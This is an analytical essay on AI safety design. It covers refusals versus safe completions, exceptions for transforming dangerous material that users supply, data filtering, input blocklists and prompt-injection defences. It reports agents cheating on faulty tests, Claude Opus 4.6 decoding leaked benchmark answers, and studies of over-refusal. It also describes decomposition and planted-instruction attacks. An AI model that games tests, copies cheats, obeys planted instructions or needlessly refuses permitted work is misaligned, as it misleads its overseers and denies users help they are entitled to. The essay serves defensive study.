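Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. The reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy, so their agreement makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with OpenAI's graders.

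### How safe answers can go wrong

The main argument for basing refusals on the answer is that a model usually cannot check whether the person asking about a toxin is a doctor or a poisoner. If both get the same limited answer, the poisoner gains nothing by pretending to be a doctor. But this works only if the limited answer is safe.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 20 models 115 tasks, each written in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, and sorting the answers to the dual-use versions by type. High-level answers that stayed on the requested topic were unsafe 58 percent of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52 percent). When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that task concretely, 19 percent of the answers were unsafe. An overview can leave out every step and still reveal a weak point, so the perfect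 safety score for the car-theft overview may have been too generous. Some of the difference may arise because models choose overviews for the riskiest prompts, but the result still shows that leaving out detail doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

The wording of a question still affected whether the answer was safe. Uppaal and colleagues put each dual-use request in five different ways. On average, a model gave only safe answers to 53 percent of these sets, only unsafe answers to 21 percent, and a mixture to 25 percent. They also asked each model how one ought to respond to the prompts it had answered unsafely, without showing it its earlier answers. GPT-5.4, which they describe as trained with safe completions, often answered correctly that the prompt called for a limited answer or a refusal.

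The method also depends on how well the scoring model recognises harm. In the car-theft example, the full answer would beat the overview if its safety score rose above about 0.63 (0.6 ÷ 0.95). Uppaal and colleagues compared their automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human raters on a harm scale from 0 to 3. The two nearly agreed on average about benign and malicious prompts, but on dual-use prompts the grader rated answers 0.71 points less harmful than the humans did. A scoring model with the same bias would reward overly detailed answers to dual-use requests, which safe completions are meant to handle. OpenAI's scoring models may be better or worse than this grader.

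Even a perfect scoring model could miss harm that builds up over several answers. *Magnet* (2026) describes how an expert can divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, and take each part to a new assistant with no memory of the others. Every answer may deserve a safety score of 1, although together they complete the project. Each question looks innocent too, so a defender would have to look across conversations instead of judging single questions or answers.

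OpenAI has begun to do this in a related area. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports significant gains over earlier models. These tests are about recognising a dangerous situation, so they don't show that the safeguard would detect a technical project split into harmless-looking parts.

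### Later versions and alternatives

OpenAI has kept the method. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the response nor any action breaks the safety policies. A bare refusal would presumably pass this test, so the rate is a poor measure of helpfulness. OpenAI measures refusals of legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. It has also extended the tests to agents, which might take a harmful action and then send a harmless final message.

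Outright refusals remain part of the training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts meant to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model handles dual-use requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. On the dual-use prompts, nine of the 18 leading models hedged but gave some help. Such an answer could be a good safe completion or a dangerous leak, and the refusal rate doesn't show which.

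Other developers have struggled to balance the two errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that scores responses to both harmful and harmless requests. During reinforcement learning, the model became better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, and a later training stage had the opposite effect. Using a teacher model about five times as large cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7 percent but lowered the score on harmful requests by 3.1 percent.

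*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), on models that read both images and text, adds a safety term to a helpfulness term and subtracts a penalty for needless refusals. When the safety term and the penalty had nearly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely, so the researchers gave safety much more weight. OpenAI's formula has no such weights, but OpenAI makes much the same choice when it decides how steeply the safety score should fall as an answer becomes more dangerous.

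*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that in current open models with safety training, the reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision to refuse or comply. The proposed training lets the model reason through risky ideas as long as its final answer is safe, and it reduced unnecessary refusals.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to produce constructive refusals without retraining the model. While the model reads a prompt, software checks whether its internal activations resemble those that normally precede a refusal. If they do, the software adjusts them to push the answer first towards a refusal and then increasingly towards an explanation and a safe alternative. The decision to intervene thus depends on the question, and the intervention changes only the form of the refusal. The main tests used two small open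 models.

Safe completions were still rare when images were involved. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models on images and text, and the best-performing family, GPT-5, gave safe completions in only 7.9 percent of cases on average.

### Why a stated wish to harm still matters

Safe-completion training still takes some account of intent. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should politely refuse a user who says "I want to blow up this building", even if the information requested is general enough to give to anyone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre. The model should answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, perhaps with a safety note. But if the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, and it should not give the volume even as that of "a sphere".

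The formula is equally harmless whether or not the user mentions an illicit plan, so refusing to give it does not protect a secret. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The rule also doesn't require the model to guess the user's intent, because the user has stated it. But the user can easily evade the rule by asking again without mentioning the plan, so dangerous information needs a limit that applies whatever the user says. The reward can reflect the rule because the scoring models read the prompt, so they can give the same sentence a safety score of 1 after one question and 0 after another.

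When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and comply, unless the answer would break another rule. It also wants the model never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, by contrast, trains models to ask clarifying questions when a request could be risky. Asking can let the model answer a legitimate request it would otherwise have refused, but a user with bad intentions can lie about them.

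OpenAI now also uses evidence from outside the conversation. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It has also relaxed its limits for some security work. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its Daybreak programme has offered approved defenders two levels of access for explicitly authorised work since August 2026. A security researcher with this access depends less on how a model interprets the wording of a request, but one without it still gets only the answers that OpenAI considers safe for everyone.

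## What may an AI do with dangerous material that the user supplies?

Limiting what a model tells everyone makes sense when the dangerous information would come from the model, but sometimes the user already has it. A moderator pastes in a threat and asks which rule it breaks, or a historian pastes in an extremist leaflet and asks for a translation. OpenAI's Model Spec has a transformation exception for such requests, which lets the model work on material it would have to refuse to write from scratch.

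In the version of October 27, 2025, the exception covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding and formatting text, and improving its grammar. It applies to "restricted" content, such as information hazards and sensitive personal data, which the model should not otherwise produce, even for research or history. It also applies to "sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may also write in some contexts, such as medical ones. Sexual content involving minors gets no exception. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an early 2025 version, the model may not produce it even by transforming the user's own text.

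The main limit is that all the restricted material in the output must come from the user's input. If a pasted set of harmful instructions has a missing or incorrect step, the model may not fill it in or correct it. The model may still tidy up the language, which makes the limit harder to follow than it looks. For example, if a misspelt chemical name could stand for either of two substances, fixing the typo means choosing the right substance, and the user's text doesn't settle which one that is.

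The user must also supply the text itself. The model may not use a link, a reference or a title to retrieve forbidden material. For example, it may translate a song that the user pastes in, but it may not provide the lyrics if the user gives only the title.

The exception covers information, not actions. A model may translate a threatening letter a user received, but it may not send someone a threat just because the user calls it part of a translation. OpenAI's other policies still apply. If a user pastes in instructions and says they plan to hurt someone with them, the model should refuse, because the exception doesn't override the rule against helping with illicit behaviour.

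OpenAI's list of changes for its August 2026 revision does not include this exception. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 revision as a reorganisation around five values, and Mowshowitz found the result "philosophically and practically similar" to the old version. He notes that the revision adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This affects the exception, because a model that may not fetch a forbidden text from a link should not ask another agent to fetch it either.

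### Does a transformation add little risk?

OpenAI gives three reasons for the exception. The user already has the material, so transforming it adds minimal risk. Many transformations, such as encoding, spell-checking and translation, don't need advanced AI, so the user could get them elsewhere. Transforming such material also has many legitimate uses, including content moderation and annotation (labelling examples, often to train other software).

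The first reason skips a step. Someone can have a document and still be unable to use it, because it is in the wrong language or because the useful parts are buried in thousands of pages. The risk that a transformation adds is the difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(harm if the model helps) − P(harm if the model refuses)

The chance of harm without the model's help depends on what the user could do with other tools. Suppose that a user who can't read a dangerous document has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm with it, and would have a 2 percent chance with a good translation. If a free translation program would raise the chance to 1.9 percent, the model adds only 0.1 percentage points. If the free programs garbled the technical terms and raised it only to 0.5 percent, the model would add 1.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk added by a translation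 depends mostly on the quality of other tools, so the fact that the user already has the document is little evidence that translating it adds little risk.

OpenAI's translation example avoids this difficulty. A user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The user already understands the sentence, so the translation teaches them nothing about drugs. But when the user can't read a dangerous protocol, a translation gives them knowledge they effectively lacked. Where a technical text is ambiguous, a good translator also uses knowledge of the subject to pick the reading that makes sense, which comes close to the clarifying that OpenAI forbids.

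The argument is weakest for summaries. OpenAI allows them, but does not list them among its examples of transformations that simpler tools can do. Suppose someone has 6,000 pages of papers from an old weapons programme, with the useful passages scattered among budgets and memos. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 200 hours, and the reader would need the expertise to recognise what matters. A model could return the relevant steps in order within minutes. Every step would come from the archive, so the summary would arguably comply with the rule against adding content. But the model would have selected and ordered the steps, which is most of the work that the user could not do.

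Other OpenAI rules would probably stop this summary. OpenAI says that the exception covers "limited" requests and that its models should never facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. An archive about how to commit fraud would be a harder case, because the harm is less extreme and the user may not have said they want to commit fraud.

Personal data raises a different problem, because the people who could be harmed are not in the conversation. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the table, which adds little to what the directory already lists. The risk grows if the user supplies several files, such as one with home addresses and another with the members of a support group for an illness. A table that joined them by name would reveal where each member lives.

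OpenAI wants the model to refuse when a user asks it to gather the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees. But if the user uploads leaked files containing the same data, the exception as worded seems to let the model tabulate them, because the model should assume that the user has the right to provide the content. OpenAI relies partly on measures outside the model to deal with this kind of abuse, such as blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity. It reasonably argues that the model often has too little context to judge, but detecting the misuse later doesn't undo the harm done by a table of strangers' addresses.

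The assumption that the model adds little is therefore a good one when the user already understands the material, or when the output contains much less than the input, as in the extreme case of a label such as "threat". The assumption fails when a lack of language skills, labour or expertise was keeping the user from causing harm, and the model makes up for it.

Developers could leave more of this to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the contrast may have widened in October 2026. A model that weighs each case could translate the historian's leaflet and decline to condense the weapons archive without a definition that separates them. But users would find it harder to predict, and a moderation team needs to know in advance that its assistant will read the next ten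 thousand posts.

### Quoting a slur and quoting a recipe

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses the word, while a moderator who reports that a post contains the slur only mentions it. Because the same word appears in both, a model or filter that reacts to particular words may treat the moderator's report as a second offence.

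OpenAI lets its models quote hateful content for critical or educational purposes, even when the user has not supplied it. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should quote a line, identify it as propaganda and explain that it dehumanises people. A reply that quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time breaks the rule. Neither reply endorses the line, so both mention it rather than use it, but OpenAI also wants the model to present the quotation critically.

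An information hazard, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, is just as dangerous when it is quoted and condemned. This is a good reason for OpenAI's stricter rule on restricted content, which has no exception for educational or historical purposes.

OpenAI treats needless refusals of transformation requests as errors too. Refusing to translate the question about cannabis or to convert the alumni directory violates the Model Spec. The biology tasks of Wintermute and colleagues and the filter comparison by Xin and colleagues suggest that such errors are common. But neither test involved moderation, translation or hate-speech labelling, so the error rates for those tasks could be quite different.

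In content moderation, false refusals are likely to affect the worst posts. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, of which 200 are threats, and its assistant refuses to classify a fifth of the threats and none of the other posts. The overall refusal rate is only 0.4 percent, but 40 threats have no label. If the site's software treats a missing label as "no violation", all 40 stay up. Annotators face a similar problem, since a hate-speech dataset that leaves out every refused example will be milder than the posts it came from. A site can limit the damage by accepting only labels from a fixed list and sending every other response to a person.

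A separate output filter can also cancel the exception, because it cannot distinguish a faithful translation of a threat from a threat the model composed, and so tends to block both. A company that wants its model to translate or quote such material must therefore either relax the output filter for that product or use an exchange classifier, which can compare the translation with the pasted original.

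### Why removed knowledge can return

A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of forbidding the model to share it. Data filtering removes the knowledge from the training text, and unlearning removes it from the model after training. Both methods affect the knowledge stored in the model, but users can still put the missing knowledge into the context.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, set out the problem in general terms. Their title is a word for using the context to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X̂ the removed material. They argue that an adversary can find a prompt for which

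M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so that the new model, given the prompt, handles the removed material about as well as the old one did.

They illustrate this with animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can explain that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would no longer understand zebras. Chemistry poses the same difficulty, because a model that can help with school essays keeps much of the knowledge that a bomb recipe depends on.

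Shumailov and colleagues conclude that queries and answers would still need to be filtered even if unlearning were perfect, although they expect filters to have limits too. They add that a refusal can reveal information. If a model declines to help with one particular chemical recipe, a malicious user learns that it may be worth pursuing.

Their paper makes its argument without experiments. The reasoning behind the transformation exception suggests the reply that a user who can supply the dangerous knowledge already has it, so the model gives nothing away. This is convincing if the user pastes in the whole recipe, but much less so if the user supplies only a harmless-looking definition and the model works out the rest, as happens with the tiger.

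### A test with filtered training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well data filtering works and whether information in a model's context can undo it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep some of them ignorant of biology relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the main training set, the team removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the total. For a shorter final stage of training, which used more specialised text, they tried two versions. One again removed every flagged document, or 9.4 percent. The other passed the flagged documents to a small trained classifier, which cleared the harmless ones, so the team removed only about 5 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of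 the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so the scores are only a proxy for dangerous ability. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, while random guessing would get 25. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

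The ignorance was also hard to reverse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. That attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a well-funded attacker could train for much longer.

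O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with the answers in the context. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and write multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, had nearly the opposite strengths. It is a round of training, done after the main training, that scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes text on a forbidden topic. Filtered models that also had this training tended not to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it. But in models without filtering, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. The table summarises these results.

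| Safeguard | Extra training on the missing biology | Answer supplied in the context | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Resists well | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Gives way much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Both safeguards | Resists well | Resists | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filtering by adding documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to teach the models wrong answers. This did not work, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

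The test with abstracts shows less than Shumailov and colleagues claim. Finding an answer in an abstract only takes reading comprehension. A model that can do it may still be unable to derive a dangerous conclusion from harmless facts or explain a long protocol, and a filtered model might do badly at those tasks because it lacks the background. The models tested were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to compete with the best of their size. A more capable model would probably make better use of what it reads.

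O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model needs a search tool to find dangerous information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may add little. This is the possession argument again, and its weakness, as with the weapons archive, is that a person who can find a paper may still need help to understand it.

The two safeguards also affect legitimate users differently. A biosecurity analyst could paste a paper into a filtered model and ask for a summary, as the transformation exception would allow. A model with circuit breaking would probably summarize the paper poorly, because the method impairs how the model processes the topic.

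Filtered models can still use what they read, which O'Brien and colleagues see as an advantage for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that had never learned the material, and the company could change who has access without retraining it.

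## When should an AI not read something at all?

A company that keeps dual-use papers in a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, decides what the model may read before the model sees any of it. Developers can do the same with websites, emails and the work of other AI agents, and can block material based on its source or content.

Software can refuse material based only on its source, such as a web address or the sender of an email. It decides without opening the page or email, so nothing written there can influence the decision. But the source is weak evidence of what the material contains. A reputable site may carry strangers' comments, and an unknown sender may be a new customer.

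A system can refuse material based on its content only if some component reads the material first. The main model can't do this screening for itself, because any page it judges is already in its context. Screening by content therefore moves the exposure to another component instead of removing it.

Having another component read the text first is still useful if that component can do less damage. Suppose a small model with no tools and no access to the user's files reads each incoming email and returns only "pass" or "block". A hostile email might trick it into returning the wrong label, but could not make it forward the mailbox to a stranger. If the small model starts afresh with each email, one email can't affect how it labels the next. The main model still reads any hostile email that the small one wrongly passes, so the protection depends on how often that happens.

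### How examples change what a model does

Text can contain planted instructions, but it can also change a model's conduct without instructing it to do anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that they could not honestly complete. In each problem, one of the visible tests passed only if the program gave a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer.

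In the team versions, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted. In most of these versions, software labelled an entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated if their record contained an accepted cheat, and 4 percent did if it contained only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Compared with none, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

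Luna agents had a 44 percent cheating rate even without seeing any example, probably because they had read in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated after reading this statement, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read it. So keeping bad examples away from agents would not have prevented all the cheating.

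Rejecting a cheat that other agents could see had only a limited effect on whether they cheated too. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the cheating rate fell from 96 to 68 percent, compared with 44 percent when the record contained no cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34 percent) also cheated. The 34 percent is hard to interpret because that experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, and such groups in other experiments cheated at rates from zero to 44 percent.

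Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. But in the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

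The table shows how well remedies worked once a cheat was visible. The starting rates differ because the experiments used different models and records.

| Remedy | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Header saying the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| Line saying an audit reversed the acceptance (Luna) | 96% | 68% |
| Note admitting that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
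| Same note (Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest agent, cheat unlabelled (Luna) | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings (Luna) | 76% | 3% |

The first row matters for any system that lets a model read material marked as untrusted. A teammate's cheat contains no instruction, so a model can ignore every instruction in the record and still copy the cheat. Warnings worked much better, but mostly when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning.

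Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would fit their written reasoning, since they often cited the acceptance. The record may also just give them a method, because the cheat was the only working code that passed the test. A developer could fix the first problem by correcting the label, but agents could still use the method. Many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, so the method probably accounts for part of the effect. This is a reason to remove rejected cheats from the record altogether, which Vaid recommends testing but did not test.

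Starting a new context may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent against 32, so most of the influence apparently did not carry over.

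A model trained to write bad code or give bad advice can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links to persona features. Vaid measured only cheating on programming problems, so the experiments don't show whether narrow examples in a model's context can have such broad effects.

The need to keep out examples of cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But a capable model won't necessarily resist bad examples. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on small open models could induce cheating in stronger closed ones. According to Vaid, it also found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied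 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### When the answers are online

An agent that has web access during a test may come across the answers. This spoils the test even without any intent to cheat, because a correct answer no longer shows that the agent could solve the problem itself.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for this in three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3 percent of the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the copy and used the copy's answer.

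The agents might have found answers mainly to easy questions, so Han and colleagues ran the affected questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. Because so few questions were affected, the leak could have added only about half a percentage point to the overall score. Papers, blogs and mirror sites can carry the same questions, so blocking one site doesn't remove all the leaks.

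Older tests are more exposed to leaks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the test set with the most leaks was MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. One agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions used. Across six medical tests, leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent.

Wang and colleagues' data also show that a web address is a poor predictor of what a page contains. They distinguish three kinds of leak: a search result that points to a test's files or a likely source of its questions, a page that contains the question, and a page that contains both the question and the answer. They detected the first kind by matching web addresses against a list of dataset hosts, exam sites and test names. On another medical test, MedXpertQA, the list matched search results for 994 of 2,450 questions.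 The agent read a page with the answer in only 23 of those cases, according to the language model that judged the pages. Matching can also miss leaks, because forums and question banks may not be on the list.

Anthropic blocks material by both source and content. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, gives a blocklist of 27 address patterns for Humanity's Last Exam, and software blocks any page whose address contains one of them. The list had grown to 73 patterns in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The additions include mirrors of Hugging Face, web archives, code search engines and a translation service, all of which can deliver a blocked page from an unblocked address.

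Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an extra check for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, in which software blocks any search result or page that contains the word "browsecomp". A plain text search is about the safest way to screen pages, since nothing written on a page can change the rule it applies. But it is crude, because it blocks a news story that mentions the test and lets through a copy of the answers that doesn't name it.

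These measures have to work against agents that may look for the answers. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a BrowseComp question when it figured out which test it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decoded them.

Anthropic therefore has another model review the transcripts afterwards, and marks an answer wrong if the review confirms that the agent got it from a leak. An improved review found 11 leaked answers in a multi-agent BrowseComp run of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Only the second run could show that the leaks had usually not made the difference.

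Checking afterwards works for tests because a tester can discard a spoiled answer. It would be much less useful if the agent had already sent an email or made a payment because of what it read.

### Sites that a browser agent avoids

A browser agent works inside a user's web browser, where the user may be logged in to email, shops and a bank. Some sites may then offer too little benefit to justify the risk. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the safety guide for its browser extension, divides the riskier sites as follows:

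| Type of site | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Adult content | Blocked |
| Known pirated content | Blocked |
| Financial | Claude asks the user for permission first |

Anthropic has changed how the extension treats financial sites. The extension blocked these sites outright when Anthropic first tested it with 1,000 users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. In September 2026, another Anthropic help page still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the blocked categories, so a user who relied on that page could expect a block and get a request for permission instead.

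Blocking an agent from a bank's site limits what it can do as well as what it can read. Reading a list of transactions is not very dangerous in itself, but an agent on the same page might also be able to make a transfer. Anthropic separately forbids the agent to trade stocks or make investment transactions. A developer that restricts actions in this way can let the agent read more, although the user's account details still enter the context.

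The details can also enter the model's context by accident. The extension takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so it reads whatever is visible, including information about other people. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts. For passwords, an add-on from the password manager 1Password fills in the login itself, so the agent can use the account without the password entering the model's context.

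Companies can set stricter rules for their staff. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes allowlists, which limit the agent to approved sites, and blocklists, which apply even if the user has given permission. An allowlist is safer because a site that nobody has considered stays closed. Anthropic takes this approach for organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law, so the extension can't open any site until an administrator allows some or changes the default. The drawback is that employees have to ask for every new site they need.

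### What a system loses by not reading

A blocklist can miss some sites and wrongly block others. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some adult or pirated sites. Its September list for Humanity's Last Exam includes "scale.com", the address of a company that helped create the test. If the software still blocks every address containing a listed pattern, it also blocks grayscale.com, which belongs to an unrelated investment firm. The February list avoided this by requiring a dot or slashes before the name.

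Such mistakes do little harm in a test. The agent loses some legitimate sources, so its score may be slightly too low, but nobody depends on its answers. A tester can reasonably block too much, as long as they publish the blocklist with the results.

Blocking a browser agent from a category of sites harms some users more than others. Most people lose little if it won't open adult sites, but someone whose intimate pictures have appeared on one without their consent may want help finding them and asking for their removal. A publisher may also want to document pirated copies of its books. These users need either an exception to the block for their task, with limits on what the agent may do on the site, or a separate tool that returns only the addresses of matching pages.

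In a team of agents, the workers have little need to see a rejected cheat, but the reviewer does, and so does whoever warns the others. An honest agent could give that warning by naming the faulty test and repeating the rule, without reproducing the code. The team could not hide every failure, though, because agents need to know what has already been tried. Showing them even honest failures carries some risk, since Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent.

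Content moderation is the clearest case for reading, since an assistant can't classify threats it won't read. If abusive posts affect how the assistant judges later ones, its operator can start a new context for each post instead of having it skip the abusive ones.

Refusing to read email from unknown senders has a similar drawback. Suppose a user receives an email that appears to be from their bank and asks the assistant whether it is genuine. If the assistant won't read the email, it can't warn the user that the link leads to a different company's site. The assistant should read it, as long as it doesn't follow the instructions in it.

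## How can an AI read hostile text without obeying it?

An assistant that reads a suspicious email to judge whether it is genuine has to understand the instructions in it without carrying them out. Most software can do this easily. When a program looks something up in a database, it can send the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. At each step it computes

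P(next token | all the tokens so far)

and the tokens so far include the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email. The role labels are only more tokens in the same sequence.

Ordinary text is full of instructions, so removing all of them from the email before the AI reads it would also remove content the user needs. A summary of a colleague's email should include "please reply by Friday", for example, and a recipe is mostly instructions. Whether an instruction is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the AI can't tell either from the instruction's grammar.

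In the simplest case, an operator asks a model to label each comment on a website "spam" or "not spam". One comment advertises cheap watches and ends by telling the model to answer "not spam". The model has to read that instruction because it is part of the comment. Obeying it would let the spammer choose the label, but the model can instead treat it as evidence of spam, since honest commenters rarely give orders to a spam filter.

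A planted instruction can do much more damage to a user whose agent has access to private data than it can by making an agent mislabel a comment. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let planted instructions extract data without the user doing anything. Natanzi and Tang note that an injection can also persist in an agent's stored memory after the conversation ends, so it may return when the user is working on something else.

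### Information without authority

OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 gives the model a procedure for deciding which instructions to follow. The model first collects candidate instructions from the Model Spec itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher authority or that a later message at the same level replaces. Instructions in quoted text, text marked as untrusted, images and tool outputs aren't candidates unless an instruction with authority explicitly delegates authority to those sources. The model therefore doesn't have to weigh the spammer's sentence against the operator's instructions.

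This works only if the application marks the comment as untrusted or quotes it. If the application pastes the comment into a user message as plain text, the spammer's sentence looks like something the user typed.

The model's own earlier messages have no authority either. If a web page gets an agent to write "next I should forward the mailbox" in its notes, the agent should not treat that line as an order when it reads the notes at the next step. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-ranking text change how it interprets higher-ranking rules, whether through commands, moral appeals or clever arguments.

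Delegation makes the rule harder to apply. OpenAI now lets models sometimes infer that a tool's output has authority, so the model has to judge whether the user would have wanted to trust the source. An attacker will try to make it seem that the user would.

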